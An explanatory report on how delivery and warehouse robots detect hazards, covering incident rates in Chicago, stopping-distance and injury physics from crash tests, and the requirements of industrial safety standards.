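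Staging encounters takes far less work than logging miles. The rule of three also applies to trials, so a robot that stops in all of 300 approaches to glass has shown a miss rate below 1% per encounter, and 3,000 approaches without a miss would show a rate below 0.1%. A small team could run the first test in a few weeks. The approaches would have to vary the panes, angles and lighting, because 300 runs at the same shop window on the same afternoon mostly repeat one result. The test measures how often the robot misses glass in its path. Estimating how often it encounters glass on ordinary routes would require the operator's logs.

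### What Starship and Serve publish

Starship's crossings are a better basis than miles for judging the risk from traffic, because its robots meet moving cars mainly at crossings. The total is also large enough for a useful estimate. One collision with a vehicle per million crossings would mean about 200 collisions by April 2026, while one per 100 million would mean two. The announcement doesn't include the number of collisions, so readers cannot tell which rate is closer to the actual one, and the Tallinn bus case is only the one that newspapers reported.

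It also doesn't define a crossing. The totals work out to 20 crossings per delivery, over an average trip of 2.2 km. That seems like a lot for ordinary streets, so the company may be counting driveways and campus paths too. If so, the risk of crossing a busy road is higher than the average risk per crossing.

Human help is also hard to quantify. Starship Technologies' *Leading the world in autonomous delivery*, an undated page with older totals, describes the robots as "99% autonomous", which could refer to distance, time or deliveries. If people steer for 1% of the distance, that is 22 metres of an average trip, enough for one or two road crossings. If they step in on 1% of deliveries, they have done so on about 100,000 of 10 million. Either way, the percentage is a poor guide to safety, because people tend to take over in difficult places, and 1% of the route can contain most of the danger.

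Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told investors on the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that its robots complete 99.9% of the deliveries they pick up, according to NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. He also said that the robots were 13% faster than in the previous quarter and travelled 7% more miles per delivery.

A completed delivery was not necessarily a safe one. A delivery can count as a success even if the robot knocked over a cyclist on the way, and as a failure if the robot stopped safely because its battery was flat. Completed deliveries also include those in which people helped the robot. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, says that remote supervisors can assist at intersections or when a robot cannot cope with the conditions. The completion rate stayed at 99.9% in both quarters while the robots became faster,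 which suggests that speed did not make them less reliable at completing deliveries, but it does not show whether they detected hazards as well as before.

An intervention rate would be more informative, but only if a company said what prompted each intervention. Serve claims a third fewer interventions but doesn't give the starting rate, so the fall could be from 300 per thousand miles to 200, or from three to two. Intervention counts also leave out obstacles the robot fails to detect, because it doesn't request help with them.

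### What Chicago has counted

Several incident counts cover roughly the same robots in Chicago. In one, Coco and Serve together logged nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles in 2025 and reported "just a handful" of safety incidents, according to The Spokesman-Review. If a handful means five, the rate is about 170 incidents per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 390.

Some of those incidents had nothing to do with perception. City records include three Serve robots that were "flipped" in December, two while standing still, and a Coco robot recovered from a canal in July. The Coco robot may have missed the canal's edge, or someone may have thrown it in.

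Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reported a far higher count from residents, who had submitted over 350 incident reports through the petition's website by December 8, 2025. That is about one report for every 85 miles the robots traveled that year.

| What was counted | Events | Miles | Events per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coco: collisions with a structure, all cities | 1 | over 1 million | 1 or slightly fewer |
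| Coco and Serve: safety incidents in Chicago, 2025 | "a handful", taken as 5 | nearly 30,000 | about 170 |
| Petition: incident reports in Chicago | over 350 | nearly 30,000 | about 12,000 |

The highest of these rates is some 12,000 times the lowest, mostly because they describe different events. The petition's website attracted people who already objected to the robots, and several of them may have reported the same robot. CBS News found that the most common complaint was obstruction, such as a robot standing in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk, though some reports described physical collisions. Dividing the petition's total by the companies' mileage therefore doesn't estimate how often the robots hit people. The comparison does show that a company's incident count can leave out much of what residents consider worth reporting.

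A robot that blocks someone's path may have misread its surroundings. It can mistake a shadow or a patch of wet pavement for an obstacle and stop on a crosswalk, where it may block someone in a wheelchair. But it may just as well have stopped for a real obstacle or to wait for an operator. Investigators can't tell these cases apart from a passer-by's complaint, but they usually could from the robot's log.

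The two broken shelters are hard to reconcile with a rate of one collision per million miles. At that rate, the two companies' robots would have driven about two million miles in Chicago by late March 2026. Even if they had driven ten times their whole 2025 mileage in the first twelve weeks of 2026, the total would be about a third of a million miles, which would mean six collisions per million. This does not prove that Chicago is more dangerous for the robots than other cities, because choosing Chicago on the basis of its two crashes inflates the estimate. But it is a reason not to apply Coco's figure to every company and every street.

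Counting incidents from press reports is also unreliable, because two reports may describe the same one. CBS News describes a man who stumbled over a robot after turning a corner, hit his eyelid on its flag and needed stitches. He may be the same man who tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus, or someone else.

Chicago's complaint data could help, now that 311, the city's non-emergency hotline, has a category for the robots. Supply Chain Dive reported in 2022 that the city intended to check 311 complaints and would probably assess the program halfway through. After the crashes, IBTimes Singapore reported that Chicago had published no totals for complaints, near misses or collisions. That article is a weak source because it garbles the date of the second crash, but the petition's demand that the city release its safety data also suggests the totals were unpublished.

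Complaint totals can rise even while the robots improve, because a new complaint category or a viral video can lead more people to complain. It would be more useful to divide the complaints by miles driven in each neighbourhood and to count collisions separately from obstruction.

### Who has to report what

Self-driving cars face stricter reporting rules than sidewalk robots. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies in the United States to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the reports. California has also required companies that test such cars to report collisions and to count how often the automated system was switched off. Companies argue about what these counts mean, especially the count of switch-offs, but outsiders can at least check companies' claims against them.

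The federal order applies to motor vehicles, which US law defines as vehicles built mainly for use on public roads, so it appears not to cover robots built for sidewalks. It is less clear whether it covers DoorDash's Dot, which also drives on roads.

Sidewalk robots are instead governed by local rules that vary from place to place. Serve's annual report says that US sidewalks are generally open to delivery robots by default, and that more than twenty-five states and some cities have laws that explicitly permit them. Los Angeles set out its permit requirements in LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021). A city without a permit system can't require reports as a condition of a permit.

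In Chicago, companies operate delivery robots under an Emerging Business Permit, and two city departments jointly manage its terms, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. One department told CBS News that the terms require companies to report injuries. The other told WBEZ, a Chicago radio station, that both departments review monthly reports from Coco and Serve.

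Chicago officials are thus better informed than the public, but injury reports leave out perception failures that hurt no one. Neither shelter crash injured anyone, and a robot that fails to detect a child causes no reportable injury if the child jumps aside. If the monthly reports also included miles driven, contacts of every kind and the share of driving done by people, the city could calculate rates that nobody outside the companies can calculate now.

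Waymo's cars have also travelled much farther than sidewalk robots. Waymo (2026) compared its crashes over more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March, with those of human drivers in the same areas, and reported 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. By the end of June, Waymo put its total at over 270 million miles. The increase in those three months is more than three times the distance that Starship's robots had covered in their history. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it had crash reports and human drivers' records to compare. Sidewalk robots lack both kinds of data. Cities do not record how often couriers on foot or on bicycles bump into people, so even a complete count of robot collisions would have no obvious human rate for comparison.

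Miles are also a poor unit for comparing a sidewalk robot with a car. A robot moving at 5 mph takes 200,000 hours to travel a million miles, while a car averaging 25 mph takes 40,000. A robot on a busy sidewalk may come within arm's length of dozens of people in a mile, while a car on a main road may pass nobody that closely. If the two had the same number of collisions per mile, the robot could still be much better at detecting people, and the people it hit would usually be hurt less.

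## Does low speed make a missed hazard harmless?

A robot that hits someone at walking pace will usually hurt them less than a car would, and operators point this out. After the Chicago shelter crash, Coco stressed that its robots have a top speed of about 5 mph, Fox Business reported. Low speed helps a robot stop before it reaches a hazard and reduces the force of the impact if it doesn't stop in time. It protects people much less if they fall or have to step into the road to get past the robot.

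### How far a robot travels before it stops

When a hazard comes into view, a robot carries on at full speed while its sensors record the hazard, its software processes the data and its brakes engage. Only then does it slow down. For a speed v, a delay t and a braking rate a,

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a).

Suppose a robot moving at 5 mph (2.24 metres per second) starts braking after a half-second delay, then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 1.12 m during the delay and 1.25 m while braking, or about 2.4 m in all. A car moving at 60 km/h with the same delay, but slowing by 7 metres per second every second, travels 8.3 m during the delay and 19.8 m while braking, or about 28 m in all.

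These delays and braking rates are assumptions, and modest changes to them matter. On a 5-degree downhill ramp, gravity cancels more than 40% of the robot's braking, and the stopping distance grows to 3.3 m. GlassGuard's processing time of 0.7 seconds per picture would alone exceed the assumed delay. In warehouses, engineers use the same formula to size a vehicle's protective field, the area in which a safety-rated scanner triggers a stop.

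The table compares the two machines, assuming cameras that take ten frames a second.

| | Robot, 50 kg, 5 mph | Car, 2,000 kg, 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 2.4 m | 28 m |
| Time to cover the last 10 m | 4.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Frames over the last 10 m | 45 | 6 |
| Frames early enough to stop | 34 | 0 |
| Kinetic energy | 125 joules | 278,000 joules |

All six of the car's frames come too late for it to stop. If its software first detected a pedestrian 10 m ahead, the car would hit them at about 57 km/h. To get as many useful frames as the robot, the car would have to detect the pedestrian from about 85 m away.

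However, the robot's extra frames do not help with a hazard such as clean glass, which its sensors can miss in all 45 frames. A low viewpoint can also reduce or remove the advantage of low speed. If a low robot can detect a descending staircase only in the last metre, it can stop in time only at 1.2 metres per second or less, given the assumed delay and brakes.

Not all delivery robots are slow. At 32 km/h, DoorDash's 159 kg Dot has about 6,300 joules of kinetic energy, fifty times as much as the robot in the table. With that robot's weak brakes, Dot would need 24 m to stop, so on the road it needs brakes closer to a car's.

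### What the impact does to a body

The best injury evidence comes from a Swiss car-crash laboratory. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility robot into an adult dummy and into a dummy the size of a child aged three to five. The robot weighed 60 kg, or 133 kg with a dummy passenger, and struck with a rigid nylon plate. It hit the adult dummy on the lower leg and the child dummy, which was about a metre tall, on the leg, chest or head.

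The tests reached 3.1 metres per second, which is above Coco's limit, but the dummies were stationary. An adult walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.5 would also collide with it at 3.1 metres per second, so a robot's speed limit does not cap the speed of the collision.

| Estimated injury | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: broken shinbone | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.2% |
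| Child: serious head injury | very low | very low | 14% |
| Child: serious chest injury, 60 kg robot | not significant | not significant | 32.4% |
| Child: serious chest injury, 133 kg robot | not significant | not significant | 50.8% |

Car-safety assessors treat a 5% chance of serious injury as good and 20% as the limit. A child's chest is about 60 cm above the ground, roughly the height of a Starship robot. A taller machine such as Dot can reach a child's head.

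The adult figures look high at the slow end. Shopping carts often hit people's shins at about 1 metre per second, and fewer than one in thirteen of those blows breaks a leg. The percentages come from injury curves developed for car crashes, which are least reliable for the mildest impacts. The child figures are uncertain too, because Paez-Granados and Billard had to scale them from adult data and chose a method that tends to overstate the risk. On the other hand, their adult dummy represents an average man, and they estimate that women over 70 have 1.89 times the fracture risk.

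Their results also show why comparing kinetic energy is misleading. The car in the first table has about 2,200 times the robot's energy, but a person who is hit absorbs only part of it. The severity of a blow depends on the closing speed and on an effective mass:

effective mass = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ mass of the robot + 1 ÷ mass of the body part).

The child dummy's head weighs 2.7 kg, so the effective mass in a collision is 2.4 kg with a 20 kg robot and still only 2.7 kg with a 200 kg robot. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulation, mass accordingly made little difference to a child's head injuries above 20 kg, while robots under 10 kg were clearly safer. KTH's 6.5 kg research robot is therefore light enough to benefit, but a 35 kg Starship robot is not. Speed matters far more than mass, with the robot's covering in between. In the simulation, replacing a hard plastic surface with rubber cut the head's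 peak acceleration by up to 82%.

The simulation and the crash tests do not fully agree at low speed. In the simulation, children have a 5% risk of a skull fracture at a closing speed of 1.41 metres per second, but in the crash tests the dummy's head had a very low injury score at 1.5 metres per second. The simulation may be too cautious, but it is a reason not to treat 1.5 metres per second as a safe limit for children.

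A robot that gives way on contact does less harm. *Unfreezing Social Navigation* (2022) tested a controller that lets a robot slide past a person after touching them. A 45 kg robot ran into a standing 80 kg person at up to 1.25 metres per second, five times per condition. The average force was about 52 newtons, below the researchers' limit of 65 newtons, which was half the pain threshold they used. But most collisions began with a peak above 150 newtons, because the controller needs time to react.

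The time a robot takes to detect a collision matters more at higher speeds. In *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015), a robot that struck a sliding dummy at 0.22 metres per second took 105 milliseconds to detect the contact, enough time to travel about 2 cm. A robot at 5 mph would travel 24 cm in the same time and then need more than a metre to brake, though the collision itself might shorten that distance.

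Glass is less forgiving than a shin. Anyone sitting behind one of the broken Chicago shelter panels would have had fragments fall on them.

### The fall after the impact

When a robot knocks someone over, it only has to start the fall, because most of the energy in the accident comes from the person's own weight and height. When an 80 kg adult falls over, their centre of mass drops by about 0.9 m. This releases roughly 700 joules, more than five times the energy of the 50 kg robot. A head that drops freely from 1.5 m hits the ground at 5.4 metres per second, more than twice the robot's speed.

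In the crash tests, the dummy's head hit the concrete hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not in one of three adult falls and seven of fourteen child trials. The risk was similar after slow and fast collisions. Falls in which the shoulder landed first caused no head injury. Similarly, *A data-mining study on the prediction of head injury in traffic accidents* reports that when a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist at under 20 km/h, the ground usually injures them more than the vehicle does.

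The tests cannot show how often a slow robot makes someone fall, because a dummy does not step to catch its balance. A healthy adult who sees the robot coming usually will, but someone who has poor balance or never noticed a knee-high machine behind them may not. Low speed probably makes a fall less likely, but it does little to make the fall itself milder. *CostNav* does not capture this difference, because it calculates the cost of an injury from the change in speed at impact. It cites crash tests at 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second as showing low risk, which is fair for serious injuries from the impact itself but not for head injuries from then hitting the pavement.

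Older people are most at risk from low-speed collisions. *Trends and Risk Factors for the Hospitalization of Older Adults* explains that poorer balance and the loss of bone and muscle make even low-energy falls dangerous after 65. A 73-year-old woman suing Starship in Arizona says one of its robots knocked her down in a parking garage, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

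Hospitals have no comparable series of robot injuries, but they treat people who fall over other things of similar height. In *Outcomes in the Older Appalachian Trauma Population After Falls Caused by Dogs*, Burns, Mannino and colleagues (2026) examined 94 adults treated at a trauma centre in the eastern United States. There were 38 hip or pelvic fractures among the 64 patients aged 65 or over, and three among the 30 younger patients. Two of the older patients died. The older group had about ten times the younger group's odds of going to a care facility afterwards.

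Like a delivery robot, a dog is low, mobile and easy to overlook. But half of these patients were walking or jogging with a dog, and some fell because the dog pulled them, which a robot does not do. A trauma centre also sees mainly the worst cases, so the figures show how badly a fall at walking pace can end but not how often falls end that badly.

Even a stationary object can injure people who trip over it. *Risk factors and injury patterns of e-scooter associated injuries in Germany* (Kleinertz, Volk and colleagues, 2023) reports that seven of 268 patients at a Hamburg hospital were pedestrians who had tripped over electric scooters, typically parked ones. Their median age was 61, and three were 80 or older. One younger patient had an open forearm fracture. *Unveiling the Surge*, on scooter injuries in Vilnius, cites earlier findings that tripping over parked scooters accounts for 29.5%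 of injuries to people who were not riding. Slowing a robot down therefore cannot remove the risk that someone trips over it.

### Harm from other people's speed

A robot can also cause a serious accident by getting in the way of something faster. A 32-year-old cyclist in Jersey City says that an Uber Eats robot cut in front of him in October 2025 and that he flew over the handlebars, suffering a concussion and a broken collarbone. The robot's top speed is 8 km/h, according to *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고* (이, 2026). The robot's maker, Avride, confirmed that an accident happened but declined to give details because of the legal proceedings.

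If his account is right, the robot's speed hardly mattered. A bicycle and rider weighing 90 kg together have about 1,400 joules of kinetic energy at 20 km/h, eleven times as much as the robot in the table. The robot's speed also hardly mattered for the bus passengers in Tallinn, who fell because their driver braked for a robot.

People may also step off the sidewalk to avoid a robot. The organizer of the Chicago petition says residents often have to step into the street, and a councillor in Glendale, California, describes broken-down robots as obstructions and recounts a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person (MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*). Both are campaigning for or considering restrictions, and neither gives a count. In Santa Monica, however, where Coco has 50 to 100 robots, the city's program manager told Tu that complaints were "pretty infrequent" (*Could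 delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*).

Few complaints do not prove that few people step into traffic to get around a robot, since most pedestrians will walk around it and forget about it. A wheelchair user may have to find a ramp down to the road and another back up, and a car passing at 50 km/h in the meantime is far more dangerous than the robot.

### When stopping is safe

A slow robot's advantage comes mostly from how little time it loses by stopping. If its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the robot brakes, waits a moment and sets off again, losing perhaps four seconds. One false alarm per thousand frames would cause 288 such stops in a working day, for a total delay of only about 19 minutes.

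A car with the same rate of false alarms would brake hard every 100 seconds. If another car follows one second behind at 60 km/h and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car hits the first at nearly 40 km/h, even if its brakes are equally good. Developers of car software therefore have a strong reason to suppress doubtful detections. The developer of a sidewalk robot can set the confidence threshold lower, so that the robot misses fewer people but stops for more shadows. This is a safety benefit of low speed, provided that the company accepts slower deliveries.

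Stopping is not always harmless, even on a sidewalk, because a robot that can brake within 1.25 m can stop faster than the person beside it expects. In the 2025 encounter in West Hollywood, Mark Chaney-Gay was riding a mobility scooter and trying to overtake a Serve robot when it cut across him and braked to a full stop, which Serve calls its robots' "fail safe state". He was unhurt but said he would have fallen if he had been on crutches, according to CBS News' *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision*. Serve said that software meant to predict where pedestrians were going and give way to them had made the robot block his path instead.

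On a crosswalk, stopping for a false alarm can be dangerous. A robot at 5 mph crosses 7 m of road in about three seconds, but a five-second stop halfway across keeps it in traffic for about eight. A car at 60 km/h covers 83 m during that stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 45 m to stop, so they must notice the knee-high robot from at least that far away. Landymore's *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive* mentions a robot that stopped at the end of a crosswalk, where a Waymo robotaxi hit it despite braking hard.

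The curb is therefore the safest place for a robot to resolve doubt about the signal or the traffic, because it can wait there with little downside. Once it is in the road, it should normally clear the lane unless something is directly in front of it, so its software needs to respond differently to the same uncertain detection. Under Estonian rules, the operator must make sure after an accident that the robot stops and poses no further danger, an official told ERR News. Those two requirements can conflict, because a robot in the middle of a road may have to move before it can safely stop.

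A robot cannot safely stop and wait on a railway track. In January 2026, a passenger train destroyed a Coco robot that had stood on a crossing in Miami for about 15 minutes, according to a witness in Fox Business' *SEE IT*. Coco blamed a rare hardware failure. Nobody was injured. However, a train at speed may need more than 1 km to stop, and objects on the track can endanger its crew, according to The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train*.

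A stranded vehicle that can still move may have to break something to get clear. In San Diego that November, a Waymo robotaxi stuck on trolley tracks reversed through a lowered barrier, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. Software that stopped for every detected obstacle would have left the car on the tracks. The Miami robot could not move, so it depended on someone reaching it in time. Coco says people monitor its robots in real time, and a delivery driver had also alerted the company, but the train arrived first.

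## How does hazard detection differ in warehouses and other buildings?

A warehouse vehicle can usually stop anywhere without creating a new danger because it rarely shares an aisle with anything much faster. Engineers have therefore built its safety system around a device used only to stop it.

### Stopping without recognition

A safety-rated laser scanner is a lidar that sweeps a single horizontal plane, usually 15 to 20 cm above the floor. An engineer draws a protective field in that plane, and the scanner triggers a stop when it detects anything inside it. Like a lidar obstacle map, the scanner does not identify the object.

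The scanner's protective field must be longer than the vehicle's stopping distance. If the brakes engage after 0.3 seconds and slow the vehicle by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 1.6 m to stop from 1.5 metres per second, but only 0.3 m from 0.5. A long field would keep a slow vehicle from approaching a shelf or turning a corner, so the scanner switches to shorter fields as the vehicle slows down. Leuze's compact RSL 200 scanner stores up to 32 sets of fields for different speeds, loads and surroundings, according to the manufacturer's product page. Its 3 m range also limits the vehicle's speed to little more than 2 metres per second, assuming the same brakes and a 20 cm margin.

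The margin is needed because a scanner's distance readings contain some error. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, studied mistakes in sizing these fields, including on transport vehicles, and insists on adding the manufacturer's supplement. A shoe also sticks out in front of the shin that the scanner measures, so a vehicle with little ground clearance needs a longer field. A heavy load matters even more, because it can weaken the braking. If braking in the example falls from 1 to 0.7 metres per second every second, the vehicle needs another half a metre to stop, and a field drawn for the empty vehicle is too short.

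Older vehicles relied on bumpers, and many vehicles still carry one as a last resort. *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development* (Norcross, Bostelman and Falco, 2015) describes tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that pressed a flexible plastic bumper against test cylinders. In head-on contact, the forces stayed well below the limits in the safety standards. But when the cylinder struck the bumper from the side within 10 cm of the vehicle, the bumper's switch did not trigger within the load limits of the test equipment. A person hit at that point could be pushed along without the bumper signalling a stop.

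### What a single plane misses

The table describes a side view of an aisle, with a vehicle whose scanner sits 20 cm above the floor.

| In the vehicle's path | Position relative to the plane | What the scanner measures |
|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | Shins cross it | The shins, so the vehicle stops |
| Wooden pallet, 14 cm high | Below | Nothing |
| Forklift tines at 50 cm | Above | The forklift's body, behind the tines |
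| Load overhanging a shelf | Above | The shelf's uprights, or nothing |
| Hole or dock edge | Below | Nothing |
| Clean glass wall | Crosses it | Often nothing, or objects behind the glass |

Forklift tines are the clearest example of a hazard for which a vehicle stops too late. Suppose the tines stick out 1.2 m from a parked forklift, and the vehicle approaches at 1.5 m/s with a protective field 1.8 m long. When the field reaches the forklift's body, the tips of the tines are 0.6 m from the vehicle. The vehicle needs 1.6 m to stop, so it hits the tips at about 1.4 m/s. A bumper near the floor would pass underneath them.

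A lidar scanner with horizontal beams does not detect the drop at a dock edge, because its beams pass over a hole just as they pass over intact floor, and both look like free space. A tilted beam normally hits the floor, so a missing return can reveal a drop.

MiR's *Obstacle detection*, part of the instructions for a Danish warehouse robot, warns that the robot cannot reliably detect staircases, loading docks, open pits, glass, overhangs or pallets below the scanner. It tells customers to put up physical barriers, such as bollards at a staircase, or objects that the safety scanner can detect. A no-go zone on the robot's map is not an acceptable substitute, because the robot may enter the zone if it misjudges its position or a wheel jams.

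Robots that work indoors have a big advantage because operators can alter the building to protect them, whereas a sidewalk robot has to deal with the street as it is. A warehouse operator can put a rail along a dock edge, or a strip of matt film across a glass wall at scanner height, which would scatter the laser light as dirt does. This protection depends on someone finding every such hazard before the robot starts work, and checking again when the layout changes.

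### What the standards require

ISO 3691-4 is the main international standard for driverless trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. Its second edition covers both the vehicle and the preparation of the area where it works (ISO, 2023). *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (TÜV Rheinland, 2021), a testing company's guide to the first edition, explains the main change from the earlier European standard, EN 1525. EN 1525 required the detection system to send a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, so an assessor has to test sensors and brakes together.

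The 2020 edition also allowed the truck to drive at its rated speed where it had more than 50 cm of clearance on each side and active person detection. With person detection switched off, the limit in the same space was 0.3 metres per second, and the area needed floor markings or extra warnings. At that speed, the vehicle in the earlier example would stop within about 14 cm.

The tests use cylinders in place of people. Norcross and colleagues report that EN 1525 and the 2012 edition of B56.5, the American standard for automatic guided vehicles, use one cylinder lying on the floor, 20 cm in diameter and 60 cm long, and one standing upright, 7 cm in diameter and 40 cm high. They take the lying cylinder to represent a torso or thigh and the upright one a lower leg. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4 also uses a lying and a standing cylinder,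 which reflect only 2% to 6% of the light.

IEC 61496-3 sets requirements for the scanner itself. Its 2018 edition prescribed test pieces in white material, retro-reflective material, and black material that reflects 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers. A certified scanner therefore has to detect dark clothing, which weakens an ordinary lidar's return. The fourth edition (IEC, 2025) changes the minimum probability of detection for one class of device and includes tests for interference from other scanners and for light that reaches the sensor indirectly. It does not cover outdoor use or devices that have to classify what they detect.

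In North America, manufacturers of industrial mobile robots follow R15.08, whose three parts cover the robot, its installation and its use. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) says the 2026 version of Part 1 makes no technical changes to the 2020 text. A3, the industry association behind the series, published Part 3 in April (A3, 2026). It makes users responsible for keeping the risk acceptable when the robot's task or surroundings change. B56.5 remains a separate standard, and ANSI (2024) lists its latest edition.

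| Standard | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | 2023 | Driverless industrial trucks |
| IEC 61496-3 | 2025 | Laser scanners and similar devices for detecting people |
| ISO 13849-1 | 2023 | Reliability of safety functions |
| R15.08, Parts 1, 2 and 3 | 2020 (reaffirmed 2026), 2023, 2026 | Industrial mobile robots in North America |
| B56.5 | 2024 | Automatic guided vehicles in the United States |
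| ISO 13482 | 2014 | Personal care robots; the next edition covers service robots |

ISO 3691-4 excludes trucks meant for public areas and refers their makers to ISO 13482. A replacement for the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 was still a final draft in June 2026. ISO says the new edition covers service robots in personal and commercial use and also considers physical contact between robots and people. The draft excludes industrial and medical applications. A robot that carries towels around a hospital probably counts as a service robot, but the building's use alone does not determine how a robot is classified. North America also has UL 3300, which covers service, information, education and entertainment robots.

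### What performance level d measures

ISO 13849-1 rates a safety function from a to e according to how often it fails dangerously, meaning that it can no longer do its job when needed. ISO 3691-4 requires performance level d for person detection and brake control. Level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 1 to 10 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running 16 hours a day, would have between one such failure every 20 months and six a year. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the vehicle's way before anybody notices the fault.

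This rating describes the equipment's reliability, not the share of hazards it detects. Suppose a vehicle encounters raised forklift tines once in every eight-hour shift, and its scanner misses them each time because they are above the scanning plane. That is 0.125 misses an hour, or 125,000 times the upper limit for level d, but the scanner keeps its rating because every component is working as designed. Missing clean glass doesn't affect the rating either, because the scanner isn't specified to detect it, even when it crosses the plane.

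Engineers calculate the chance that a scanner will miss an object it is designed to detect. An annex to the IEC standard relates that chance to the accuracy of the distance readings. If the readings scatter around the true distance with a standard deviation of 2 cm, an object at the edge of the field will appear outside it half the time. With a margin of 6 cm, or three standard deviations, a single reading misses the object about once in 740 times, and with 10 cm, about once in 3.5 million. A scanner that waits for several readings in a row, to avoid stopping for dust, needs a larger margin because all of them must fall inside the field.

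The required level also depends on the people nearby. ISO 13849-1 bases it on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid the harm. For serious injuries and frequent exposure, its method gives level d if people can get out of the way. If they hardly can, it gives level e, which is ten times stricter. A forklift driver can usually step aside, but a patient on crutches may not be able to, so the same vehicle could need a more reliable safety system in a hospital than in a warehouse.

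### Cameras and learned detectors above the plane

Many warehouse robots carry depth cameras to cover the space above and below the plane their scanners sweep. One robot compared in *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) has two safety scanners, two depth cameras and short-range proximity sensors.

The cameras fill only part of the gap. Those on MiR's robot cover heights of up to 1.8 m at a distance of 1.2 m. They ignore anything lower than 3 cm plus 1 cm for each metre of distance, because otherwise the floor would look like an obstacle. A cable cover 5 cm high is therefore detectable only within 2 m, slightly more than the 1.6 m the vehicle in the earlier example needs to stop. The cameras also have trouble with glass, do not detect holes or descending stairs, and are unreliable for thin objects such as pallet forks. MiR tells customers not to count them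 as protection for people in a risk assessment. They probably prevent many collisions in normal operation, but nobody has certified how often they work.

Some 3D cameras have a safety rating. The sensor maker SICK claims in *High-tech integration made easy* (2023) that its safeVisionary2 detects raised panels and the upper bodies and arms of people who lean into the vehicle's path. The camera is rated at performance level c, one level below what ISO 3691-4 requires for detecting people, so it supplements the scanner rather than replacing it. A 3D camera's detection field also has to start above the floor. DGUV warns, in an example about a fixed robot, that people can get underneath a field that starts more than 20 cm up. On a vehicle with both devices, the scanner can cover much of that space.

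*Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) proposes a cheaper way to find low objects close to a robot. A lamp or laser casts a stripe of light across the floor, and a camera monitors the stripe for breaks. An object under the stripe also shifts it toward the robot, and the size of the shift gives the object's height. If the light leaves the robot 15 cm above the floor and lands 60 cm away, an object 3 cm high shifts the stripe by 12 cm, which is much easier to measure than the height itself. A hole should shift the stripe away from the robot or make it disappear, but a polished floor might also make it disappear by reflecting the light away from the camera.

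Learned detectors could recognise a tine or a crouching worker, but their reliability is hard to prove. Engineers can estimate how often a scanner's circuits fail by testing its components, but a neural network can miss a person even when every circuit works, so engineers have to count its misses over many encounters. If a vehicle meets someone ten times an hour, its network would have to miss fewer than one person in 10 million encounters to stay below one miss in a million hours, the upper limit for level d. By the rule of three, showing this would require 30 million encounters without a miss. The hospital robot's detector described earlier fell far short of that standard.

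The protective stereo cameras specified in IEC (2022) avoid part of this problem because they detect people by measuring distance and don't have to recognise them. However, the specification covers devices whose smallest detectable object is up to 20 cm across, so a camera at that limit could detect a torso, miss a forklift tine and still meet its specification.

Similarly, training a detector to recognise an object does not by itself enable a robot to avoid it. *LOCO*, a dataset Mayershofer and colleagues published in 2020, labels pallets, containers, pallet trucks and forklifts in photographs of logistics sites. A detector trained on it can find a forklift, but to avoid the tines, a robot must also measure the distance to their tips.

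A more direct test is to put difficult objects in front of the vehicle. The standard guide ASTM F3588 lists objects with features known to have interrupted automated vehicles. It includes forklift tines, a ladder, a table, a cable cover and an intravenous drip pole, as well as cylinders and a flat plate from B56.5. A buyer who asks a manufacturer for results on these objects would learn more about which objects the vehicle fails to detect than from the performance level.

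Injury records provide little evidence of how well mobile robots detect people. Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) identified 41 deaths, 83% of which involved stationary robots, so at most about seven involved mobile ones. That number is reassuring, but mobile robots were rare for most of that period, and a count of deaths leaves out nonfatal injuries and near misses.

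### Staff, visitors and patients

The requirement to stop for a stationary person works well when people know how the vehicles behave. According to TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 did not cover people who walk toward the vehicle or step sideways into its path. Even with perfect detection, a vehicle can hit someone who does this. Suppose a vehicle with a 1.8-metre protective field is moving at 1.5 metres per second, and a visitor looking at a phone walks toward it at 1.6 metres per second. They collide about 0.6 seconds after the visitor enters the field, while the vehicle is still moving at 1.2 metres per second. If someone steps out from behind a shelf half a metre ahead, the vehicle has barely begun to brake when it hits them.

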